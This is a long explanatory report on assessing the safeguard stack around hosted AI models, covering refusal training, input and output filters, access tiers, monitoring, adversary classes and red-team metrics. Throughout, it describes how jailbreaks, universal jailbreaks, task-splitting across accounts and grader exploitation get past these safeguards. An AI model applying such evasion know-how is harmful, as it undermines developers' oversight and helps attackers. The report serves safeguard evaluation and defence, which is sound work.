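# Assessing every layer of protection against AI misuse, and grading the whole against different adversaries

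## The layers of protection and why testing the model alone is not enough

Most people who use a large AI model reach it on its developer's computers, through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Hosting the model gives the developer several chances to stop someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The developer can train the model to decline, run separate programs that check requests and answers, ask customers who they are, and read the records afterwards and close accounts. Together, these measures are called the safeguard stack, and each kind of measure is a layer.

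Assessing a stack means estimating how much harm remains possible despite it. This is usually measured as uplift, the extra expected harm that the model's availability makes possible compared with a world without the model. A model that repeats an answer found in a textbook adds almost no uplift, however alarming the answer looks. Uplift depends on what the person asking can already do and on every layer between that person and the answer, so testing the model alone covers only part of what determines it.

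### One request, from sign-up to ban

Suppose an attacker trying to break into a hospital's network asks a hosted model for code that exploits a known flaw in the hospital's server software. A security engineer at the hospital could send an identical request to find out whether the server needs repair.

When someone creates an account, the developer typically gets their email address, payment method and IP address. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding a know-your-customer (KYC) check, as banks do. Before giving someone access to a dangerous capability, the developer would ask for a government ID, search lists of known terrorists and review the person's earlier queries. This check can turn an attacker away, or tie a real name to the account, which will deter some people. But it cannot establish intent, so an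 attacker with a clean record would pass.

The account then falls into an access tier, a set of capabilities open only to users who have passed a given check. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has such tiers in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. They range from individuals who want to harden their own code to organisations that protect many others, and OpenAI says that more powerful or more permissive capabilities call for stronger vetting and monitoring. The need for tiers was pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned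 a broad release in which only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. The attacker, in an ordinary tier, may therefore get a more restricted service than the hospital's engineer does. A tier cannot establish who is using the account on a given day, or whether a vetted user's purpose has since changed.

The next layer is the input filter, a classifier that sorts inputs into categories, usually by computing a probability that the input is harmful. Some filters are themselves language models. Others, called probes, are very small programs that read the main model's internal activity while it processes the text. When the score passes a threshold, the system can block the request, add an instruction that steers the model towards refusing, or hand the conversation to a weaker model. Shah and colleagues list six kinds of information that a detector could use: the prompt, the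 model's first draft of an answer, the earlier conversation, the user's past conversations, other users' conversations, and background about the user. Using all six would add cost and delay and intrude on users' privacy, so a developer may use fewer. A filter that reads only the current prompt cannot tell the engineer from the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, adds that a language model prompted to act as a filter is prone to miss a harmful task when the user splits it into innocent-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts.

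The threshold is a compromise between missing attacks and producing false positives, which are harmless requests that the filter flags as harmful. Because harmful requests are rare, false positives can outnumber correct alarms. In an invented example, a service receives ten million requests a day, a hundred of them from attackers, and its filter flags 99% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the rest. The filter catches 99 attacks and stops about 10,000 ordinary requests. A developer that cannot accept that many complaints raises the threshold, which lets more attacks through.

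If the request passes the filter, the model may still refuse it. Developers teach it to do this through refusal training, in which they give it examples of refusals to imitate or reward it for the harmless one of two answers. The model can use the whole conversation and respond more subtly than a filter, for instance by explaining the flaw and how to patch it while leaving out the working exploit. However, it must still rely on what users say about who they are.

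The training is also fairly shallow. Shah and colleagues cite a finding that most of its effect comes from changes to the first few tokens (word fragments) of an answer, and they infer that adversaries may easily subvert it. One way to do so is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Shah and colleagues doubt that training can ever make a model fully robust to jailbreaks. Researchers have written over 9,000 papers on a similar weakness in image classifiers, and an attacker with full access to such a classifier can still fool it easily. Refusing a plain request and resisting a disguised one are separate abilities, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers them in separate chapters.

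An output filter checks the model's answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off partway. It can catch misuse that an input filter misses, because a disguised request can still lead to an answer that is plainly an exploit. But it has no information about where the code will be used.

The developer logs requests and answers so that somebody can later look for patterns that no single exchange reveals, but logging does not block anything. The Frontier Model Forum considers logs valuable and cost-effective, though it concedes that many users will not want a company to keep their conversations, and that customers with classified or sensitive work may need access without detailed monitoring. Logs therefore tend to be incomplete. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it monitored its models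 across most internal and external uses, which implies that some uses were not monitored.

A human or automated reviewer may examine the account later, when the developer has the most evidence. An account that asked about the hospital's payroll staff on Monday, its server on Tuesday and ransom payments on Wednesday looks unlike an engineer's. But by the time of the review, the attacker already has the code. Human review is also slow and hard to scale, so developers tend to reserve it for cases that an automated filter has flagged.

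The last layer is enforcement, which ranges from a warning through suspension and a ban to a report to the police. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break or circumvent the company's safeguards may lose access or face other penalties. A banned attacker loses the account but keeps any answers already obtained, and the developer cannot be sure that a new customer is not the same person. The value of a ban therefore depends on how hard the first layer makes it to open another account.

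### The argument that safety is not a property of the model

The engineer and the attacker with the same request illustrate an argument that the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Whether help does harm depends on what the recipient does with it. The recipient also decides how much of that context to reveal, and an adversary will hide it or lie. The model then gets the same text from good and bad users and has to treat them alike, so in practice it will help some attackers and turn away some legitimate users. Better training does not help, because the input does not contain the missing information.

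Their clearest example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software. A phishing email may say that a project has an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the attacker never shows it to the model, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They also argue that most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could not help a bioterrorist could not help any bioengineer either. Disinformation presents the same problem, since a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading frame afterwards.

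None of this requires a jailbreak, because the model that writes the phishing email is working as its developer intended. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that developers might one day fix jailbreaks, but that would not prevent this kind of misuse.

They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also think that a company hosting a model can detect misuse more easily by looking back over an account than by judging each query as it arrives, because an account may hold hundreds of queries and an actual attack may by then have supplied evidence of intent. They would also change the job of the red team, the people or programs that a developer uses to attack its own safeguards to measure their strength. They think a red team should find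 out what adversaries can newly do with a model, rather than whether anyone can misuse it, since someone always can.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind put far more effort into the model itself, but they agree that judging misuse requires looking at the broader deployment context. They hold that, at least for specific inputs, examining the model is enough to judge misalignment, where a model knowingly acts against its developer's intent. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) supports the same conclusion about misuse with an experiment that removed dangerous material from the models' training text. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge, but they could still use it when somebody supplied it in the conversation, for example through a search tool. The same model is therefore safer in a product without search than in a product with it.

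Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception to their argument for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and they want models to refuse to produce it. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that the model cannot tell whether the person shown has agreed. They added that refusing to make any nude images is still a worthwhile tradeoff, one that many developers make.

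That correction is a large concession. If refusing everybody is sometimes worthwhile, the model does not need to tell attackers from other users. It only needs to recognize requests where legitimate users lose little from a refusal and attackers gain a lot from an answer. A request for a complete protocol for producing and spreading a dangerous pathogen qualifies, but a question about keeping cells alive in a dish does not. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) similarly replied to the essay that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This seems right, and it means refusals are useful for a fairly narrow range of requests.

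The essay is also partly out of date. It treats the model as a supplier of text that someone else puts to use, which was reasonable in 2024. A model like Astra can carry out much of an attack itself, and because it has to work on the target's systems to do so, it has more context than in the phishing case. Missing context is therefore a smaller problem than it was, probably much smaller in cybersecurity, but it remains a problem because a user can still falsely claim to have the owner's permission.

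A refusal rate measured on the model alone may exaggerate the danger, because a filter or an access tier would have stopped requests that the model answered. It may also understate the danger, because refusal tests miss attacks made up of questions that the model has good reason to answer. They also miss attacks through a fine-tuning API, a service that lets customers train the model further on their own data, which can weaken its refusals. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both individually and together. Individual tests locate the weak component, and combined tests can expose failures in how components interact, even when each works properly alone.

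### How to divide the stack

Published schemes divide the layers of protection differently. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the research centre GovAI and the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), maps five practices onto three levels: the model, its deployment, and governance. Shah and colleagues separate measures inside the model from measures in the system around it, then add security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and work to strengthen society's defences. The Frontier Model Forum uses five categories without levels. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts protections by stage: research, internal deployment, and external deployment.

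Four layers are enough for an assessment of misuse: refusals, filters, access controls, and monitoring with enforcement. The table shows how they correspond to the first three schemes.

| Layer | GovAI and SAIF | Shah and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Post-training techniques | Harmlessness post-training | Behavioral alignment |
| Filters | Monitoring | Monitoring | Detection and intervention |
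| Access controls | Access control | Access restrictions | Access control |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Monitoring | Monitoring; access restrictions | Detection and intervention; access control |
| Outside the four layers | Pre-training data filtering; pre-deployment evaluations | Capability suppression; weight security; societal readiness | Capability limitation; supporting ecosystem |

The main departure is to separate filters from later review, which all three schemes put under one heading, because the two need different tests. A filter acts within seconds on one exchange, so testers measure how many attacks get past it. Review acts on a whole account after the fact, so testers measure how long detection takes and how much help the attacker gets in the meantime. Removing dangerous material from the training data falls outside the four layers because it changes what the model can do,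 and a capability test with safeguards switched off will already reflect it.

### The order of the work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has asked which metrics to use to measure the strength of safeguards, and what thresholds on those metrics suit a given level of risk. Both answers depend on which attackers the safeguards must stop, so an assessment starts by deciding that.

1. Define the adversary. Safeguards that defeat a bored amateur may fail against a funded group, so the assessor first fixes the money, skill, time and access of each class of attacker.
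2. Test each layer. Shah and colleagues advise giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers do.
3. Check coverage. The assessor lists the ways to reach the model and records which layers are active on each.
4. Combine the results into an estimate of the remaining risk. Multiplying the layers' failure rates together is tempting, but it is valid only if the layers fail independently, and one weakness may defeat several at once.
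5. Grade the whole stack, separately for each class of adversary.
6. Decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.
7. Repeat. Attackers find new methods and developers change their products, so a grade describes the stack only as it stood on the day of the test.

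## Defining the adversary and the required strength

In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out a five-step procedure for assessing safeguards against misuse. Each step produces a written record, so an outsider can check whether the developer has done it.

1. State the requirements. The developer writes down what the safeguards must prevent, by whom and under what assumptions.
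2. Describe the safeguards. The developer lists system safeguards, which stop people with access from getting harmful help; access safeguards, which keep people out altogether; and maintenance safeguards, which keep everything else working over time. Protection against theft of the model is outside the scope.
3. Document the evidence. It may include red-team results for single components and for the whole stack, scores on existing sets of harmful requests, and automated attacks by other AI systems. An outside party should gather some of this evidence or at least judge it.
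4. Plan regular reassessment. The developer commits to testing again after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The result is a written justification, which the developer ideally shows to outside critics and publishes, with redactions if necessary.

The justification in step 5 can be no more exact than the requirement in step 1. The institute suggests deriving requirements from a company's usage policy. If the policy forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with the model, the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. No developer could meet that requirement if it were taken literally, because it covers every user, including an intelligence agency, and every attack, including a crude phishing email. It becomes possible to meet only once the developer names the threat actors and the assumptions, as the institute also advises.

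### From "robust to jailbreaks" to a testable requirement

The requirement "robust to jailbreaks" is vague because it doesn't specify who is attacking, what they want or how long they keep trying, and any of these can reverse the result. Suppose a jailbreak works on 2% of tries and the tries are independent. An attacker who gives up after five tries succeeds about 10% of the time, while one who makes a hundred succeeds about 87% of the time. A tester could therefore call the same model robust or broken depending on which number of tries they picked.

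Developers' own policies also often fail to define the attacker clearly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. The coding company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining either term, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor at all. Zhang argues that two companies can therefore appear to measure the same risk while assuming different adversaries, and that readers of the results may not notice.

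A testable requirement names a harm, an actor and a threshold. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how to choose them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that risk stays below a stated threshold. In their example, a developer translates a label from its safety policy, such as "high risk", into a number T, which could be expected deaths or financial damage per year. The developer then picks one pathway to that harm and one kind of person who might follow it. A requirement on this pattern could read:

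> The service may add no more than T expected deaths a year through biological pathway Y, when each person attempting it has no relevant training, less than $30,000 and up to six months, and can find every published jailbreak.

A red team cannot observe expected deaths, so the requirement needs a second part that a test can fail:

> Paid testers at least as capable as these people, facing the full stack, must each spend more than 200 hours on evasion before getting useful answers to half of a fixed set of requests from pathway Y.

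Suppose the safeguards must keep every tester from getting a given amount of harmful help for at least 200 hours. If one tester gets it in 60, the safeguards fail. The 200 hours is invented. A real figure has to come from an uplift model, which estimates how much the risk falls when getting that help takes an adversary a given amount of time, money and exposure.

Clymer and colleagues want red-team members to be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, with comparable resources and strong incentives, so that the test understates the strength of the safeguards. A developer can easily hire people who are better at evasion than a novice, but probably not a team that is better than an intelligence service's. If a requirement names a state as the adversary, the developer therefore needs some other kind of evidence, or else has to admit that nobody has tested whether the safeguards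 meet it.

### Four reference actors

RAND, a US research organisation, published the best-known scale of adversaries in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five operational capacity (OC) categories describe operations to steal a model, and RAND matched each one to a level of security that could likely stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reused the categories for the theft of research know-how. Each category's budget is an upper limit for a single operation.

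| Category | People | Time | Budget | Existing resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access to the organisation |
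| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Stealing a model takes different abilities from misusing a hosted one. RAND uses "skill" mainly to mean skill at breaking into organisations, but a would-be poisoner with an ordinary account needs knowledge of chemistry and a jailbreak. RAND also has no reason to count an attacker's accounts, although what a banned user can do next depends on having another account.

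Clymer and colleagues start from misuse. Their novice has little or no experience in the relevant field, has less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on an attempt. This novice does not fit RAND's scale, because they have more money than an OC2 professional but less skill than an OC1 amateur. Zhang avoids this problem by rating six attributes separately: technical sophistication, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A small extremist cell might then rate low on money and infrastructure but high on knowledge and time.

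Grouping adversaries with similar resources into four threat actor classes is a workable compromise. Six separate ratings would describe each actor better, but they produce far too many combinations to grade a stack of protections against.

| | Lone novice | Skilled individual or small group | Organised criminal group | State-backed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Under $30,000 | Up to $50,000 | Up to $1 million | $10 million or more |
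| Skill | No relevant training; copies published jailbreaks | One to four people with professional or graduate skill; can devise jailbreaks | About ten experienced professionals with divided roles | 100 or more specialists in several fields |
| Time | Two weeks to six months | Up to six months | Several months per operation | A year or more |
| Accounts | One to three, in the person's own name | Up to 20, some with false details | Hundreds, bought or stolen | No practical limit, through front companies and resellers |
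| Tolerance of legal exposure | Low before the attack, since an arrest would end it | Low to moderate; withdraws if identification looks likely | High; treats bans and fraud charges as business costs | Very high; has legal cover at home |

The novice's money and minimum time come from Clymer and colleagues, and the criminal and state budgets come from RAND's OC3 and OC4. OC5 is the extreme end of the state-backed class. RAND's $10,000 for OC2 would give the skilled individual less money than the novice, so the table uses $50,000, the top of Zhang's "low" tier for money. The rows for accounts and legal exposure are working assumptions, which an assessor should replace if they have evidence about a particular service, such as the price of a stolen account.

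Some adversaries will still fit these categories badly. RAND puts insiders in OC3 despite their modest means, because they already have access. For a hosted model, the equivalent is an employee who misuses a vetted customer's permissive access tier. An assessor can treat this person as a skilled individual who starts inside the tier, and test that case separately.

RAND points out that states maintain and reuse tools, so each further operation costs much less. People often overlook this when they estimate an attack's cost, and assume the attacker has to build everything from scratch. A jailbreak that costs $500,000 to develop may be cheap for a state that can use it on many projects.

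Each class describes what people have before they use the model. Otherwise, a novice who performs at an expert level with the model's help would count as an expert, and the assessment would leave out that uplift.

The assessment changes considerably with the class of adversary. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of safeguards that act while a model is running, rated thirteen of twenty mechanisms adequate against low-capability users, six against medium-capability users and three against the most capable. These ratings are not measurements, but the decline is plausible because developers designed measures such as output filters and request limits with ordinary users in mind.

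Which classes matter also depends on the model. A model that can explain a textbook protocol mainly helps novices, while one that can plan original research may help experts as well. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), safeguards on its 2025 Claude models mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. Anthropic can no longer rule out from its tests that its models meaningfully help sophisticated users, so it has put broader restrictions on biological research queries to newer models such as Claude Fable 5. An assessor who considered only novices would miss the reason for that change.

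### How the pathway changes what safeguards must do

A harm pathway is the series of steps from a request to actual damage. The same person needs different help along different pathways, so a stack of protections may be strong enough for one pathway and too weak for another. Biological and cyber pathways differ in how many requests they need, how much they resemble legitimate work, how quickly the harm occurs and how varied the routes to it are.

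The number of requests an attacker needs matters because each one is a chance to detect them. If monitoring detects 3% of harmful requests, independently of one another, an attacker who needs one answer escapes detection 97% of the time, while one who needs fifty escapes about 22% of the time. The defender gains less from these extra chances if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that gets the model to answer nearly all requests in a harmful domain, because whatever hides the first request will probably hide the rest. Clymer and colleagues concede that a safety case like theirs is difficult to justify when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

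Biological projects tend to need many requests. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher planning experiments on avian influenza exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. But the number depends on the task and the model. Another user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. In cyber operations, the number of requests is becoming a poor measure because a single instruction can start an AI agent on a long series of actions. A test should count the agent's actions as well as the user's requests.

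Misuse in both fields overlaps heavily with legitimate work. Anthropic's classifiers did not block the orthopoxvirus application, which involved removing a viral gene to weaken the virus. Identifying genes that help a virus evade the immune system is equally useful for weakening the virus and for preserving or enhancing its ability to evade. The cyber pathway has the same problem, as in the example of the hospital engineer and the attacker, so both pathways depend heavily on identity checks and account history.

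The pathways differ most in speed. After a model has helped with a biological design, someone must still obtain materials and do laboratory work, which may take months. Clymer and colleagues therefore give their hypothetical developer one month to repair its safeguards or restrict access after it learns that risk is on course to exceed the threshold. Cyber operations can leave far less time. Criminals in Anthropic's report went from first access at a software company to bulk theft of its data within hours. In another break-in, they used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

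A ban the next morning would have come too late for either company. Most of the protection against fast attacks has to come from layers that act before or during the exchange. Review and enforcement can still prevent the harm from slow attacks, where a report to the authorities may be more useful than a ban. Clymer and colleagues leave fast pathways an open question, so their method currently suits the biological case better. But review and enforcement can sometimes help against fast attackers too. The same criminals used one victim's stolen AI credentials for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and earlier detection could have spared some of them.

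If there are hundreds of ways to cause a harm, a fixed set of test requests will cover only some of them, which limits how far the results generalise. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work, such as writing simple malware. If attackers cannot get help with those, they probably cannot get it with the rest. This seems reasonable for refusals and filters, but the developer still has to show that the chosen tasks are the easiest to get help with.

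### Who misuses models in practice

Developers' reports on the accounts they have banned are the main public evidence about real adversaries. Anthropic's 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes most of the reference actors.

A group with apparent links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, its AI agents rewrote the code until it was no longer detected. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole data and threatened to publish it unless they were paid. A politically motivated hacker used stolen credentials to run a campaign against several victims. The biological cases involved working scientists, some with state or military connections, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm.

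None of Anthropic's biological cases involves a lone novice seeking a biological weapon, the central figure in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. This is weak evidence that such people are rare, because Anthropic chose cases that were notable and novel and warns that they are not typical. An amateur's clumsy request that the model refused would be unlikely to qualify.

Some cases fit more than one class of adversary. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build Mali's intelligence service a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. This person had only one account but was backed by a state. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application was a reseller's and served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so an assessor cannot assume that each account has only one user.

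For cyber misuse, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the actor posed, the model's contribution and the possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more users asking for help with operating inside networks they had already entered.

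Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. The highest-scoring actor, a suspected state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, used 30 known attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. It stood out because it had built software that let the model chain the stages of an attack with little human help. The score measures how concerning a case is rather than the chance that an attack succeeds, so skill may still matter. But the finding suggests that a red team playing the skilled individual should have agent software as well as a chat window.

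These figures don't measure the share of misuse that comes from each class. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, which probably favours long and active operations. Anthropic's investigators find cases through its own detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, so they miss any adversary who avoids all of these. The undercount is likely to be largest for the best-resourced states. RAND's interviews with national security experts suggest that the public never hears of the vast majority of those states' attacks.

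The same selection limits what the reports can prove about safeguards, because they cover only people who were caught and can't show how many were not. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) calls it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts the company described, but disruption can be brief. Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. The platform also used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, so misuse that falls on one service may have moved to another.

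There are almost no recorded cases of the most serious harms. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern that has not yet happened. An assessor can use threat reports to set realistic figures for an adversary's accounts, tools and persistence, but experts still have to judge how many novices will attempt a biological attack in a given year. The requirement should state that number openly, because the estimated risk rises in direct proportion to it.

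## Testing refusals and filters

To check whether refusals and filters meet a requirement such as 200 hours of evasion per tester, assessors usually have paid testers attack the safeguards. The assessors record how long the testers take to get answers to a fixed set of harmful requests, and how good the answers are.

### Setting up the test

The assessor starts by writing the harmful requests. The Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, worded so that they revealed nothing dangerous. Only four of the submitted attacks got a substantial answer to the hardest question, while more than thirty got one to the easiest, so ten easy questions would have made the same safeguards look much weaker. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a malicious person would need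 answered to get real help, so a set for a biological pathway should follow the steps of that pathway. The assessor also needs harmless requests on the same subjects, to see what the safeguards block by mistake.

The next step is to recruit the red team. Anthropic advertised through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (standing offers to pay for reported flaws). It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 took an active part, defined as sending at least 15 queries and running into the filters at least three times. Payment rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report, and Anthropic paid a total of $95,000. It described the safeguards to the testers, and after a first submission it told them which answers had passed and let them try again. Real attackers don't get this much help.

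Such testers are a fair stand-in for the lone novice and probably for the skilled individual, but a poor one for a criminal group with a million dollars. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), gives direct evidence of this gap. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for one of the systems it tested, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. To assess protection against stronger actors, an assessor therefore has to hire specialists and give them better access. For Astra, OpenAI told four private red-teaming firms which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. Its own red-teamers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

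Testers should attack all the layers together, as they are deployed to customers. One report in the 2025 test seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged the answer. The filter had worked, so a test of the filter alone would have missed the error. Cunningham and colleagues also found bugs that amounted to jailbreaks, and they call end-to-end testing essential. Testing everything at once is often impractical, though, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how to test components separately and combine the results. The assessor should therefore record which layers were active for each result, including whether flagged testers lost their accounts.

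The last step is to grade the answers, and a plain yes or no is not enough because a jailbreak can produce anything from a vague paragraph to complete instructions. Both Anthropic papers compare each answer with those a helpful-only model, one that its developer has not trained to refuse, gives to the same question. A language model turns the helpful-only model's answers into a rubric, a checklist of key facts, and a second program counts how many of those facts the tester's answer contains. If the helpful-only answers average ten facts and the tester's has six, it scores 60%. Anthropic counted a score of 50% or more as a success, and Cunningham and colleagues paid extra for "strong passes" of 75% or more. An assessor can use the same scores to sort answers into useless, partial, substantial, strong, and as good as the helpful-only model's.

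Testers may score well by exploiting the grader rather than by getting past the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues concluded that their most successful participants had mostly exploited the rubric, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied. A specialist should therefore read the highest-scoring answers. In cybersecurity, the assessor can also run the code. OpenAI rated jailbreaks of Astra partly by whether the jailbroken model could still build working exploits on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. The four firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

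### What each metric hides

The most common metric is the attack success rate, the share of a fixed set of attacks that get a harmful answer. The rate depends on the choice of attacks at least as much as on the safeguards. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty hunters' prompts, 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model and 14% against one with refusal training. An input filter cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output filter cut it to 0.5%. They then built a second set of only those attacks that worked on an unprotected model. Of these, 86% succeeded against refusal training alone, and under 5% succeeded with filters.

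Refusal training let through 14% of one set of prompts and 86% of the other. The two experiments used different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that can hardly explain the gap. More likely, many bounty hunters had reworded their questions so heavily that even a model that did not refuse gave nothing harmful in reply. A success rate is hard to interpret without the rate for an unprotected model on the same prompts.

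An average success rate also doesn't show which attacks succeed. Suppose a test applies 100 attack methods to the same ten questions, and ten of the thousand attempts succeed. The success rate is 1% whether the successes are scattered across methods or all come from one. If they are scattered, an attacker needs a new method for nearly every question. If one method works on all ten, it is a universal jailbreak, and whoever finds it can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues looked for a universal jailbreak in their second collection and found no single transformation that worked on all ten of their questions.

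The number of hours to the first universal jailbreak is closer to the required measure, but it is easy to misread. Sharma and colleagues estimate that their testers spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), an average of about 26 hours for each of the 183 active testers. The test therefore provides little evidence about someone who works on the problem for 200 hours.

If testers find no universal jailbreak in H hours, and every hour is equally likely to produce one, then the true rate is below about 3/H with 95% confidence. For 4,720 hours, that limit is about one jailbreak per 1,570 hours, so an attacker who works for 200 hours could have up to a 12% chance of success. The real chance may be higher, because one person working for 100 hours learns things that ten people working for 10 hours each do not. The 4,720-hour total is also uncertain, because the researchers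 calibrated it with the testers' own reports, which may be too high.

Jailbreaks often make a model less capable, so the quality of the answers they unlock matters. Claude Opus 4 normally scores 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Under two attacks similar to ones that had beaten the older filters, it scored 32.3% and 49%. A novice who cannot tell which answers are wrong gains less from such a model than the number of answers suggests. Grading with a rubric can miss this, because a rubric rewards correct facts without necessarily penalising the errors around them. The two attacks lowered the score by very different amounts, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that attackers can probably find others that weaken the model less.

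False positive rates are usually calculated over all traffic, which hides how much they differ between groups of users. If 1% of conversations concern biology and a filter wrongly blocks 5% of those and nothing else, its false positive rate over all traffic is 0.05%, but a virologist would see one harmless question in twenty blocked. Rates on specialist questions are more informative. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%, so mistaken refusals rose almost fivefold. OpenAI can reduce mistaken refusals for vetted users by giving them more permissive filters.

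A filter's computing cost affects safety because a developer has a reason to leave an expensive filter off its cheaper products. A cost figure should come with the share of traffic that the filter checks, since a developer can halve the cost by checking half as much traffic.

### Astra's 91.5% and the adaptive attacker

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9% to 64.1%). The intervals don't overlap, so chance does not explain the difference, but the choice of prompts may explain part of it. AI systems built to attack other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, wrote the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it therefore expects the older models to score low. By the same logic, Astra's score is probably higher than it would be against prompts designed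 to defeat Astra.

Astra might also have learned to recognise the style of the attacks used to train it. OpenAI guarded against this by taking half of the test prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which makes it believable that Astra really is harder to jailbreak. But the prompts were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how Astra holds up against a person who reads a refusal and tries something else.

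The test covered only the model, with the production filters off, so its results don't measure the strength of the whole stack. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, refused just 5.8% of the high-risk attacks in the biological part of the test. But Sol's safeguards held in July 2026 when the research organisation FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, as it reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The filters presumably stopped much of what the model would have answered.

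So the 91.5% measures how often Astra's own training withstands a fixed set of attacks written for its predecessors. It does not measure the filters, how useful the answers that got through were, or how long a determined person would need to find a new attack.

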